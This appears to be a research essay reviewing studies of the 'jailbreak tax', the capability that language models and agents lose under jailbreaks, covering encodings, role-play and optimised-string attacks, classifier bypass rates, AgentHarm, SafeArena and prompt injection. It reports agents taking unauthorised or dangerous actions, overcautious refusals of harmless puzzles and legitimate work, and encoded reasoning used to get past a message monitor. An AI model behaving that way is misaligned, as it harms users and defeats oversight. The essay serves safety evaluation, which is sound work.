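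The preprint is also inconsistent about what counts as a successful jailbreak. It first defines success as any response other than a refusal, and the formula for JailUtil uses that definition. A later passage requires the answer to be correct and in the required format. Every successful answer would then be correct, so JailUtil would always be 100% and the tax on GSM8K would always be about −6%. The reported taxes would be impossible under that rule, so the researchers almost certainly used the first definition. *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026), which reuses their maths-refusing Llama 3.1 70B, also counts any final answer as a success, correct or not.

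It is unclear how they treated a right answer in the wrong format. If they counted it as a failed jailbreak, the success rate would be too low but the tax would change little. If they counted it as a wrong answer, some of the tax would reflect poor formatting instead of poor maths. Counting it as wrong could also favour the many-example prompts, if their examples showed the model the required format.

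### From maths to harmful tasks

A model that has just learned to refuse maths may have shallower refusals than one with extensive safety training, so a jailbreak may need to disturb it less to get past them. Claude's smaller loss on EvilMath is not clear evidence against this, because that test changed the model, the questions and the baseline as well as the kind of refusal.

The maths problems, like the exam questions, also give no credit for a partly correct answer, whereas a partly correct answer to a harmful request could still help an attacker. The 91% loss is therefore more useful as evidence that a jailbreak can severely damage an aligned model's work than as an estimate of how much harmful help the jailbreak would remove.

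For a more direct test, Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training. These versions would provide the missing baseline for real harmful tasks. Researchers could use tasks that a program can grade reliably, such as those in cybersecurity.

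## Harmless science questions put to frontier models under jailbreaks

Nikolić and colleagues tested models from 2024, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Attackers have also turned to more elaborate jailbreaks as safeguards have improved. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much ability Claude models lose under this newer kind of jailbreak.

Without teaching the models to refuse anything, the researchers wrapped ordinary science questions in a jailbreak and counted how many the models still answered correctly, much as the Berkeley group had done with GPT-4o and exam questions. The researchers didn't pair the questions with harmful tasks, so they are only a loose benign control, but most are about biology because many of the jailbreaks targeted Anthropic's safeguards against bioweapons.

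The 28 jailbreaks came from outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, from expert testers at the British and American government AI institutes, and from published papers. Nineteen use encodings, and the other nine rely on role-play, optimised strings and similar methods. Each is a fixed template that a script can apply to any question, so no second model rewrites the question.

All five benchmarks are multiple-choice. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. The biology part of WMDP, which Nikolić and colleagues also used, mostly tests recall. VCT covers virology, ProtocolQA has questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, and CloningScenarios covers planning experiments that copy and join pieces of DNA.

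The five models were Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Of these three types of Anthropic model, Haiku is the smallest and Opus the largest. Opus 4.6 did worse than expected on the plain questions, so the researchers also ran it at maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason at length before it answers, bringing the total to six configurations.

### Keeping the best of ten prompts

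A jailbroken model's accuracy depends partly on how the tester asks for the answer. A model that gets an encoded question wrong when it has to answer immediately may get it right if told to decode the text first. A tester who tried only one wording could mistake the effect of a poor prompt for lost ability, and a determined attacker would try several wordings.

Zhu and colleagues therefore wrote ten prompting strategies. In one, they asked the model for the answer immediately, and in others they asked for step-by-step reasoning, self-criticism or decoding first. For every combination of model, benchmark and jailbreak, they ran all ten and kept the highest accuracy.

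The score on the plain questions is also the best of ten, which matters just as much. Suppose a model's best score is 56% under a jailbreak, and on plain questions it scores 60% with the simplest prompt and 70% with its best one. The model has lost a fifth of its performance measured against 70%. It seems to have lost only 7% measured against 60%, because the gain from the better prompt hides most of the damage.

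No single strategy was best in more than 20.2% of the 840 combinations. Decoding first was most often the best strategy for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking (34% of the time), while answering immediately was most often best for Haiku 4.5 (26%). The weaker models apparently couldn't make much use of the extra instructions. With one fixed strategy, the researchers would have underestimated retained accuracy by several percentage points on most jailbreaks.

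Keeping the best score requires an answer key to tell which strategy did best. Someone asking for help with a weapon doesn't have one and may not recognise the best of ten answers. The jailbroken scores are therefore closer to the best result an attacker could get than to a typical one.

The multiple-choice format also makes a confused model look more capable than it is. In the five strategies that used two turns, the model received the answer options in plain text even if the question was encoded, so a model that couldn't read the question could still pick the most plausible option. An attacker who needs open-ended instructions would have no answer options to give the model.

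### How much ability the models kept

The table shows accuracy on two of the benchmarks, first on plain questions and then averaged over the 28 jailbreaks. The last two columns give the average jailbreak tax, calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | CloningScenarios | Average tax, all five benchmarks | Average tax without CloningScenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% | 33.1% | 33.6% |
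| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% → 51.4% | 63.6% → 44.7% | 24.3% | 23.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 18.6% | 16.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% → 68.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.8% | 10.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% → 70.9% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.4% | 9.9% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% → 87.3% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 7.7% | 3.5% |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5 lost 25.5 percentage points, which is 39% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 5.1 points, or 5.5%.

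Averaged over all five benchmarks, Haiku's accuracy fell by 20.4 points and Opus's by 7.1. Haiku's loss is a little under three times Opus's in points, but more than four times Opus's as a share of normal accuracy (33.1% against 7.7%), because Haiku's normal accuracy is lower.

Both measures probably understate the damage to Haiku, because guessing among four options already scores about 25% on GPQA Diamond. Haiku normally scores 39.6 points above guessing but only 14.1 points above it under a jailbreak, a loss of nearly two thirds. By the same calculation, Opus at maximum thinking lost about 8%.

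An attacker cares about how capable the jailbroken model is, regardless of how much ability it lost. Under the average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. It also came within five points of Opus 4.5's normal score on each benchmark and exceeded it on GPQA Diamond.

The loss also varied widely between jailbreaks, which the averages don't show. Simple encodings, which had greatly reduced GPT-4o's scores in the Berkeley group's exam test, barely affected the stronger Claude models. A few elaborate encodings remained difficult for every model. The average loss would probably be lower if fewer of the jailbreaks tested were encodings.

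### One benchmark with 33 questions

CloningScenarios accounts for nearly two thirds of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. The model's tax was 24.5% on CloningScenarios, 6.3% on VCT, 5.5% on GPQA Diamond, 2.3% on WMDP and zero on ProtocolQA. The average was 7.7%, and it would be 3.5% without CloningScenarios.

That benchmark is very small. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, a public implementation of the test suite that includes it, lists 33 questions for CloningScenarios and 108 for ProtocolQA. All the plain-question scores in the table are consistent with 33 questions. The 97.0% is 32 correct answers out of 33, and the 73.2% under jailbreaks is an average of about 24 correct answers.

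The baseline is uncertain because each question counts for three percentage points. A standard 95% confidence interval for a score of 32 out of 33 is about 85% to over 99%. If Opus's true accuracy were 85%, its tax on this benchmark would be about 14% and its five-benchmark average about 5.6%. The researchers also picked the best of ten scores, which favours lucky runs, and a lucky baseline would raise the calculated tax for all 28 jailbreaks.

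Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop of eight questions, though, and a large loss could be expected on this benchmark because its questions are long. A typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to each one, roughly seven times as many as on any other benchmark. The researchers capped the model's output at 16,384 tokens, so it may sometimes have reached the cap while decoding. If so, a higher cap might recover some of the lost accuracy.

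Without thinking, Opus 4.6 solved 25 of the 33 plain questions. With thinking, it solved 32, but it averaged 24 under jailbreaks. The jailbreaks lowered its score by roughly as much as thinking had raised it, perhaps because the model spent much of its effort on decoding. Thinking still raised its jailbroken score from 62.7% to 73.2%. The jailbreak tax increased only because thinking raised the score on plain questions by more.

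CloningScenarios is also easier than the work it represents. In *LABBench2*, a successor to the original suite, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report that its questions cover a narrow aspect of each scenario and that models now surpass human experts on it. Their replacement requires a complete cloning protocol, which a program checks. Accuracy on the successor suite was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the original, depending on the model and type of task. If jailbreaks do most damage on long, multi-step tasks, a test of complete protocols might show a larger loss of capability than 33 multiple-choice questions can.

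### Why a jailbreak costs ability

A model can't answer an encoded question that it can't decode. Zhu and colleagues examined GPQA Diamond transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and found that successful decoding correlated strongly with the precision of the answers (r = 0.793, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Opus 4.5 could decode four of the encodings that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

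Part of that correlation may come from general ability, since a stronger model is better at both decoding and science. But failed decoding is a simple explanation for Haiku's results. Haiku lost a similar amount on every benchmark, between 30% and 39%, and the subject of a question matters little if the model never decodes it.

Failed decoding can't explain all of the lost accuracy, because Haiku also did worse under role-play and other jailbreaks that leave the question readable. Sonnet 4 and stronger models lost less than 10% under most of these jailbreaks. The losses may come from the extra instructions, which weaker models are less able to ignore.

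For models that can decode the text, the jailbreak tax seems to be larger on questions that need more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark needs by subtracting a model's accuracy when it answered immediately from its accuracy with the best reasoning prompt. The average gap was 1.1 points on WMDP, 6.8 on ProtocolQA, 7.5 on VCT, 17.2 on CloningScenarios and 24.7 on GPQA Diamond. The rank correlation between this gap and the jailbreak tax was 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the two rankings differed only by a swap of two neighbouring benchmarks. It was 0.60 for Sonnet 4 and 0.30 for Haiku 4.5.

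With only five benchmarks, a random ordering would agree at least this well in 5 of 120 cases. The three high correlations are also not independent, because they come from the same benchmarks and jailbreaks. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the accuracies in the paper give a correlation of only 0.60, because GPQA Diamond needs the most reasoning but had only the third-highest tax. The benchmarks also differ in subject and length, and Zhu and colleagues call the pattern "suggestive rather than conclusive".

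Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was no higher for harder maths problems. The two results are compatible because difficulty is not the same as the need for reasoning. Even the easiest maths problems in that study needed several steps, whereas many WMDP questions need almost none.

A jailbreak's length, measured as the number of tokens it adds to the question, predicts its tax better than any other property that Zhu and colleagues tested. The rank correlation between length and tax was 0.69 across all 28 jailbreaks. It was 0.59 among the encodings and 0.72 among the rest, so the relationship isn't just a difference between the two groups. But a jailbreak can be long because its encoding is elaborate, because it stacks several methods or because it gives lengthy instructions, and token count doesn't separate the effects of these.

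Unusual text might have been the real cause of the capability losses, since many encodings look nothing like normal writing. To check, the researchers measured how well Sonnet 4.5 could predict each token of the jailbroken prompts. Less predictable prompts did not tend to have larger losses (a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be chance). Adjusting for length changed the correlation to 0.13. Some of the longest encodings repeat a small set of symbols, so they are predictable but take a lot of work to decode. With only 28 jailbreaks, the data fit any adjusted correlation from about −0.3 to 0.5, so unusual text could still have a moderate effect.

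*All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025), which Zhu and colleagues cite, found that models reasoned poorly when they had to write their reasoning in an encoding, even though they could translate the same encoding accurately. When a jailbreak requires the answer to be encoded as well as the question, a model that decodes the question, reasons in plain language and encodes only the result should therefore lose much less capability than one that has to do all its reasoning in the encoding.

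That would help explain why thinking made such a difference on GPQA Diamond, where Opus 4.6 lost 15.0 points without thinking and 5.1 points with it. Both runs used the same model and jailbreaks, so the difference can't come from better training or more knowledge. Thinking probably helped by giving the model room to decode the question and reason about it before answering, although Zhu and colleagues didn't test this directly.

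### Do more capable models lose less?

The average jailbreak tax on the Claude models fell at every step from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. This appears to contradict the earlier finding that larger Llama 3.1 models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they tested different attacks. The largest losses in the Llama study came from rephrasing attacks, which may have changed some questions so much that the original could not be recovered. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, which preserve the question for any model that can decode it. Two thirds of their attacks were encodings, which the Llama study did not test, and more capable models are better at decoding. Both results can therefore be correct for the attacks tested.

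Both included an optimised-string attack of the same design, which Zhu and colleagues found barely reduced performance at any level of model capability. Such an attack can't show whether more capable models lose more or less performance, because there is almost no loss to compare.

The studies also cover different ranges of ability. Without a jailbreak, Llama 3.1 405B scored 82.8% on WMDP, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models, scored 82.2%. The studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the weakest Claude model is about as capable as the strongest Llama model. Models may need to reach a certain level before extra ability reduces the capability they lose under jailbreaks. The Llama models also belong to one generation and differ mainly in size, while the Claude models differ in training as well. Better training on following long instructions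 could reduce the loss without making the model larger.

The choice of prompts may have made the Claude trend steeper. The strongest models gained most from being told to decode first, so keeping the best of ten prompts helped them more than it helped Haiku. Nikolić and colleagues asked for answers in one format. If they had tried ten prompts per jailbreak, the 405B model might have recovered more of its accuracy than the 8B model. Publishing the Claude results for each strategy separately would show how much of the trend remains with a single fixed prompt.

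Thinking effort explains less of the disagreement, because the average tax had already fallen from 33.1% to 11.4% among the Claude models that ran without thinking. Still, Llama 3.1 has no thinking mode, and thinking clearly helped Opus 4.6.

The studies' baselines differ in a way that is harder to assess. Nikolić and colleagues used an unrestricted model as the baseline and excluded refused questions when calculating accuracy under jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues used each Claude model as its own baseline, on questions it normally answers. They divided the correct answers by all the questions, so a refusal provoked by the jailbreak would count as lost ability, as in the exam test with GPT-4o.

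Such refusals happen with Claude models. *Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) is a small benchmark of long puzzles that combine several subjects, and some of the puzzles are encoded to make them harder. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped with a refusal on all four of the long encoded puzzles, although they were harmless. Swayne blames overcautious safeguards around the model. Four puzzles are too few to generalize from, and Zhu and colleagues tested other models, but a count of refusals would show whether they affected that study's results too. If the stronger models were better at spotting a jailbreak and refused more often, their true loss of ability would be even smaller than reported.

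The clearest way to settle the dispute would be to run both sets of jailbreaks on both families of models, using the same prompts and method of counting refusals. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the Claude results on another developer's models.

The nearest evidence from other model families comes from harmless questions in obscure wording. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) made the wording of reasoning problems harder to follow without changing their logic. Undergraduates did almost perfectly on both versions. On number-series problems, accuracy fell by 87% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 79% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 20% to 45% for models built for reasoning. GPT-5 held up better than the others. These results fit the idea that models with more reasoning capacity lose less when a prompt is hard to read, and they suggest that the effect isn't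 peculiar to Claude. However, the prompts were not jailbreaks, and the general-purpose models were already struggling with the original number-series problems.

### What a safety case can claim

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on lost ability in a safety case. They also say that risk assessments should not lower their estimate of the help a jailbroken model could give unless someone has tested that specific combination of model, jailbreak and task.

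This advice doesn't depend on the average loss of ability, or on whether the trend holds for every family of models. A safety case that relies on lost ability holds only if every jailbreak an attacker might use seriously damages the model's ability, so a single jailbreak that does little damage is enough to undermine it. In the Claude study, one strong optimised attack got past the deployed safeguards almost every time and barely reduced the models' ability.

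It would take much stronger evidence to show that jailbreaks no longer reduce ability. All the results come from harmless questions put to one developer's models. Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses carry over to harmful requests, but a model has no reason to refuse a harmless question. Losses on harmful requests could be larger if partly overcome refusals also spoil some of the answers. A preliminary experiment with agents in the same paper also found much larger losses than the question-answering tests.

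Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer work against Anthropic's deployed models. The company screens conversations with classifiers, separate AI systems that block harmful exchanges. Zhu and colleagues put 25 harmful biology requests through each jailbreak and passed the results to the current classifier, which blocked nearly all of them for most jailbreaks. Some complex encodings got between 52% and 92% of the exchanges through, but they reduced the models' ability by about a third. The average tax of 7.7% therefore comes from jailbreaks that an attacker mostly couldn't use on these models, so it isn't a good estimate of the loss a successful attacker should expect.

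Other developers' safeguards may not block the same attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI found one for less than $300 on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost above $14,000. The ranking doesn't measure how much ability a model loses when it is jailbroken.

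Developers can still account for lost ability when they have measured it for a particular jailbreak. Anthropic does this in a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, which it published after redeploying Claude Fable 5. The rating depends partly on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. It goes down if many outputs don't work and it takes an expert to pick out the good ones. A jailbreak that provides no gain counts as informational, the lowest rating. An empty jailbreak would get that rating, but only after someone had checked what the model could still do under it.

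## Agent tasks in harmful and harmless versions

A multiple-choice question needs one answer, but an agent usually has to get several connected steps right. It may have to find an email address on a web page and send a message to it, and the message is useless if the agent misreads the address. A small drop in reliability at each step can therefore greatly reduce success on a long task. Suppose a jailbreak lowers an agent's chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%, and one wrong step ruins the task. The agent loses 4% of its normal success rate on a one-step task, 19% on a five-step task and 56% on a twenty-step task.

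Real losses should be smaller than this, because agents can notice mistakes and try again. Many graders also give partial credit for correct steps. A non-refusal score of 50% could then come from an agent that finished half its tasks or from one that half-finished all of them, and the second agent would probably do much less harm.

The same model can also refuse less often as an agent than as a chatbot. AgentHarm (Andriushchenko et al.) includes chat versions of many of its agent tasks, which require no tools. Under the same jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 29.5% of the agent tasks and 72.7% of the chat requests, while GPT-4o refused 9.1% and 31.8%. A low harm score in a chat test is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave as an agent.

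### How AgentHarm scores a run

AgentHarm has 110 base tasks, ten in each of 11 categories of harm, such as fraud and harassment. Each base task has four versions, with detailed or open-ended instructions and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, for a total of 440. A task needs between two and eight tools. The tools are imitations that return prepared results, so an agent can "order" a forged passport without contacting anyone.

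The rubric for the passport task requires the agent to call all the necessary tools, call them in the right order, write to the right address and ask for the passport. A language model judges the last condition, and a simple program checks the others. An agent that got only the address wrong would meet three of the four conditions and get partial credit.

Another language-model judge reads all the agent's messages to decide whether the agent refused. This judge's mistakes change the refusal rate and the non-refusal score, but not the harm score, which comes from the rubric.

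The harmless versions of the tasks require similar work to the harmful ones. For example, one harmful task is to build a website where people can trade illegal drugs, and its harmless version is to build one where they can trade handmade crafts. Both require the same search tools and much of the same code.

The table compares the formula's predicted harm scores, in the product column, with results on the 264 tasks in the public test set.

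| Model | Prompt | Refusal rate | Non-refusal score | Product | Reported harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | plain request | 85.2% | 91.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | jailbreak | 16.7% | 81.9% | 68.2% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | plain request | 48.9% | 90.1% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o | jailbreak | 13.6% | 84.2% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | second attack | 84.5% | 84.0% | 13.0% | 29.5% |

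The formula works well for the first two models. It fails for Claude 3 Opus under a second attack, which often gets an agent to make a tool call before any refusal. The runs that the judge marked as refusals must have averaged a harm score of about 20%. They account for more than half of the model's harm score under this attack, so a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee a low harm score.

Readers can also easily mistake a harm score for a measure of willingness. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, reports that GPT-4o's "compliance" under the jailbreak rose to 73% while its refusals fell to 14%. The 73% is the harm score. GPT-4o complied with 86% of the requests, and its harm score was lower than that because it did some of the work badly.

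### Did the jailbreak preserve the agents' ability?

Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that the jailbroken agents had largely kept their abilities. They compared each agent's non-refusal score on the harmful tasks under the jailbreak with its score on the harmless versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 82% on both. GPT-4o scored 84.2% on the harmful tasks and 89.9% on the harmless ones, which would be a jailbreak tax of about 6%. The gap was widest for GPT-4o mini, which scored 69.8% on the harmful tasks and 79.9% on the harmless ones.

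The harmless tasks ran without the jailbreak, so this comparison changes both the task and the prompt. If the harmful tasks were easier than the harmless versions, that difference in difficulty could hide damage to ability from the jailbreak. The results for another 132 private tasks include no harmless versions.

The harmful and harmless versions of the tasks differ in difficulty. Without a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 hardly ever refused the harmful tasks and scored 83.0% on them, compared with 77.7% on the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also rarely refused, scored higher on the harmless tasks (67.7%) than on the harmful ones (62.7%). If the harmful tasks were as much easier for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as they were for Mistral Large 2, its baseline would be about 87%, and its jailbreak tax would be about 6% instead of almost zero.

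Comparing the harmful tasks with and without the jailbreak avoids this problem, but then the mix of accepted tasks changes. GPT-4o's non-refusal score fell from 90.1% on the 135 tasks that it accepted in plain form to 84.2% on the 228 that it accepted under the jailbreak. If the jailbreak did no damage and GPT-4o still accepted the original 135, the other 93 must have averaged about 76%. That is quite plausible, so the drop may have nothing to do with the jailbreak. (GPT-4o also sometimes replaced a harmful message with a harmless one, which lowers the score without any loss of ability.)

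The private tasks show how misleading this comparison can be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's non-refusal score on them rose from 37.4% on plain requests to 80.7% under the jailbreak. The lower score covered only the plain requests Claude had accepted, about 35 in all, and it was a poor measure of the model's ability, since the jailbreak surely didn't double that ability.

Models that almost never refuse provide a better test, because they attempt nearly the same tasks with and without the jailbreak. They can stand in for helpful-only models. The table gives their non-refusal scores and the jailbreak tax calculated from them.

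| Model | Test set | Plain request | Jailbreak | Jailbreak tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | public | 62.7% | 61.9% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | private | 66.0% | 59.4% | 10% |
| Mistral Large 2 | public | 83.0% | 80.5% | 3% |
| Mistral Small 2 | public | 75.8% | 73.0% | 4% |

These losses are small, and they support the researchers' conclusion better than the comparison with the harmless versions does. But these models rarely refuse even without a jailbreak. A jailbreak might cause larger losses in a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if refusals that are only partly overcome make some of its work worse.

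The conclusion also covers only one jailbreak and fairly easy tasks. The jailbreak left the request in plain language, and Zhu and colleagues later found that such jailbreaks usually reduce capable models' performance on science questions only slightly. A test with difficult encodings or longer tasks could have given a different result.

An attacker can also recover some lost performance by repeating a task. In a separate test, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran each jailbroken task five times with random variation in the agents' outputs. Mistral Large 2 averaged 67.4% per attempt, but 90.8% when they kept only the best of the five. The model had refused no tasks under this jailbreak in the main test, so the gain probably came from avoiding mistakes. To benefit as much, an attacker would have to recognise the best run.

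### A helpful-only agent on research tasks

Zhu and colleagues used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 for their agent experiment, so refusals can't explain a drop in its scores. The tasks came from an internal Anthropic benchmark of open-ended biology research. The agent searched the web, started other agents to handle parts of the work and combined their results into a final answer. The researchers ran 30 tasks without a jailbreak and then under each of nine jailbreaks, five of which were encodings.

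Without a jailbreak, the agent scored 58.6%. The nine jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40.0%, to about 35%. The reported losses for Opus 4.6 on single questions were 8–15%. One encoding lowered the agent's score by only 1.7%, but every other jailbreak lowered it by at least 10%, and the worst lowered it by 75.6%.

Part of the difference comes from requiring the agent to work in encoded text. When the researchers first applied the encodings, the agent decoded the task once and did everything else in plain language. A monitor that read its messages would have caught this, so the researchers told the agent to keep its work encoded throughout. Guo, Sleight and Roger found that models reason poorly in an encoding even when they can translate it. The question-answering tests didn't force Opus 4.6 to reason in encoded text, so the larger loss may come as much from encoded reasoning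 as from the length of the tasks.

The agent only partly followed the instruction, and between 27.5% and 76.5% of its turns stayed encoded, depending on the encoding. Full compliance would probably have lowered its scores further, but an attacker who put more work into adapting the jailbreaks might lose less than 40%. The loss in a realistic attack could therefore be higher or lower than 40%.

The optimised attack barely reduced the models' ability on science questions, but it lowered their scores much more on the agent tasks. Zhu and colleagues think that the attack's text displaced the agent's task instructions, so the agent worked on the wrong thing. The score alone doesn't show whether the attack weakened the agent or only diverted it from its task. The difference matters because an attacker could probably fix the second problem by adapting the text.

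The sample is also only 30 tasks, so the standard error of the baseline could be as large as nine percentage points, and all nine losses depend on that baseline. If the agent's true score without a jailbreak were 50%, the average loss would be about 30%, which is still much more than the same model lost on single questions.

Encoded reasoning can't explain the losses under the four jailbreaks that used no encoding. The agent lost more than 10% under each of them, whereas the stronger Claude models had lost less than 10% on science questions under most jailbreaks of that kind. Zhu and colleagues suggest that errors may compound across steps, but they didn't test this. Opus 4.6 lost 11.4% on single questions without thinking, and if it lost that much at every step, the total loss would reach about 40% after four steps. Running the same jailbreaks on tasks of increasing length would show whether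 the loss compounds.

### Why the two results differ

AgentHarm's jailbreak reduced capability only a little, while the jailbreaks in the biology experiment reduced it a lot, but the two results are compatible. The AgentHarm tasks use about three or four tools each and give partial credit. The biology tasks are long and open-ended, and five of the nine jailbreaks forced the agent to handle encoded text. Model strength can't explain the larger loss in the biology experiment, since Opus 4.6 is much more capable than any model in the AgentHarm study.

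The biology experiment has the better control because it runs the same model on the same tasks with and without each jailbreak. AgentHarm has far more tasks and models, but its best evidence about lost ability comes from a few models that rarely refused in the first place. I'd trust AgentHarm more on whether a simple jailbreak can leave an agent competent at simple crimes, and the biology experiment more on whether an elaborate jailbreak can disrupt long research.

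When an agent scores low on AgentHarm under a jailbreak that leaves the request readable, damage from the jailbreak is an unlikely explanation, although the agent may have been too weak for the task even without it. Damage could account for much of a low score on a long research task under an encoding.

### Later benchmarks with paired tasks

Some benchmarks don't test agents. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for instance, compares models with and without attacks but covers only single prompts. Some agent benchmarks pair harmful and harmless tasks more carefully than AgentHarm does.

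Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *SafeArena*, gave web agents 250 pairs of tasks on imitation websites, including a forum and an online shop. To separate safety from ability, they calculated a normalised safety score:

normalised safety score = 1 − (pairs with both tasks completed) / (pairs with the harmless task completed)

An agent gets no credit for failing at a harmful task if it can't do the harmless version. The table gives the results without a jailbreak. The completion rates combine the paper's figures for two groups of tasks.

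| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Refusal rate | Normalised safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.2% | 7.6% | 64.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 22.8% | 31.4% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.4% | 14.0% | 30.0% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3.2 90B | 8.4% | 11.2% | 11.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-2-VL 72B | 24.4% | 26.0% | 0.7% | 21.5% |

Llama-3.2 90B ranks as the second-safest model on harmful tasks alone, mostly because of its poor ability. It refused few of these tasks and completed even fewer of the harmless ones. The normalised score only partly corrects for this, since it still puts Llama slightly above GPT-4o, which refused almost three times as often. Llama's normalised score is also based on only about 21 pairs.

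The correction is incomplete, as Qwen-2-VL 72B's results show. The model refused almost nothing, yet it failed at about a fifth of the harmful tasks whose harmless versions it had completed. An agent can apparently get a normalised safety score of about 20% through ordinary mistakes.

Small differences between the harmful and harmless versions of a task can cause such mistakes. In one pair, the agent had to find a product in an alphabetical list and rename it. The product was near the top in the harmful version and further down in the harmless one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed only the harmful version.

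Tur and colleagues also tried a jailbreak, but only on the harmful tasks. Llama's completion rate rose from 11.2% to 22.8%, while its refusal rate barely changed (from 14.0% to 13.3%, by a slightly different measure). The jailbreak left the agent with less of the task to do, so the rise probably came from easier work rather than greater willingness. An attack can evidently improve an agent's performance as well as damage it. Testing harmless tasks with the same reduction in work would have shown how much of the rise to expect from the easier work alone.

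In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) added "skills", which are written instructions for ordinary procedures such as uploading files, to both the harmful and harmless versions of tasks. The skills weren't attacks. They tested five models on tasks from AgentHarm and two other benchmarks. With the skills, success on harmless tasks rose by 10.3 percentage points on average, and completion of harmful tasks rose by 6.1 points. Some of the low harm scores without skills therefore probably came from a lack of know-how.

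On the AgentHarm tasks, the skills raised harmless success by an average of 10.8 points but harmful completion by only 2.4, so something other than ability, presumably refusals, was still preventing most of the harm. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, however, harmless success rose by 7.4 points and harmful completion by 12.0. Better ability alone explains this result less convincingly, and the skills may have made the models less cautious. One agent refused to microwave a phone until it was given the skills, then put the phone in and turned the microwave on, even though it recognised the danger.

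Zhang and colleagues also counted any unsafe action, whether or not the agent completed the harmful goal. In one set of 316 paired runs, 50 went from safe to unsafe when the agent had the skills, and 11 went from unsafe to safe. In 24 of those 50, the agent never completed the harmful goal, so a grader that counted only completed tasks would have missed them.

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) used the design closest to a full benign control in *Jailbreak Context Lingers*. They wrote 192 workplace tasks that combine legitimate work with a request for an unauthorised action in one version and an authorised action in the other. They ran both versions with jailbreak text and with neutral text of similar length, on eight open-weight models. Before continuing, the agent received either a neutral reminder about the remaining work or a reminder to check that its next actions were safe and permitted.

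This design could measure the jailbreak tax directly, but the study was about how agents respond to safety reminders. Its counts of completed harmless tasks combine runs with jailbreak text and runs with neutral text, which hides any loss due to the jailbreak.

The combined counts still show why harm rates should be read alongside performance on harmless tasks. After the neutral reminder, Llama-3.1-8B took the unauthorised action in 8.7% of cases and Qwen3.5-27B in 12.6%. Llama's slightly lower rate may partly reflect weaker ability, since it completed only 4.0% of the harmless tasks, compared with 60.5% for Qwen. However, Llama may have been more capable of harm than its 4.0% suggests, because an unauthorised action can take a single tool call while a whole task takes several. A closer control would score the authorised action separately from the rest of the task.

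One model, Qwen3.5-9B, did less harm with the jailbreak text. It took the unauthorised action after both the neutral reminder and the safety reminder in 35.3% of cases with the neutral text and 22.6% with the jailbreak text. The jailbreak could have disrupted the model's work or made it more suspicious. The model finished a harmless task after the neutral reminder but not after the safety reminder in 52 of 374 cases with the jailbreak text, compared with 5 of 374 with the neutral text. It explicitly refused the legitimate work in 23 of these 57 cases, so suspicion probably explains at least part of the drop in unauthorised actions.

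## Agents whose goal is replaced by injected or rewritten instructions

In AgentHarm and SafeArena, the user requests the harmful task, so the agent has no other task to return to. Goal replacement adds a second goal. In a prompt injection, a third party supplies the new goal, which competes with the user's request. When someone instead rewrites the agent's instructions, usually the system prompt, the new goal has the same authority as the old one.

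An agent may fail to pursue a new goal because it objects to the harm, because it is loyal to its original task, or because it can't carry out the new one. Suppose a user asks an agent to comment on a software project, and an injected message tells it to delete the project. A loyal agent ignores the message because its user asked only for a comment. It would ignore an injected request to post a second comment for the same reason, and it might well delete the project if the user asked. We therefore learn little about whether an agent objects to harm when it ignores the injected message.

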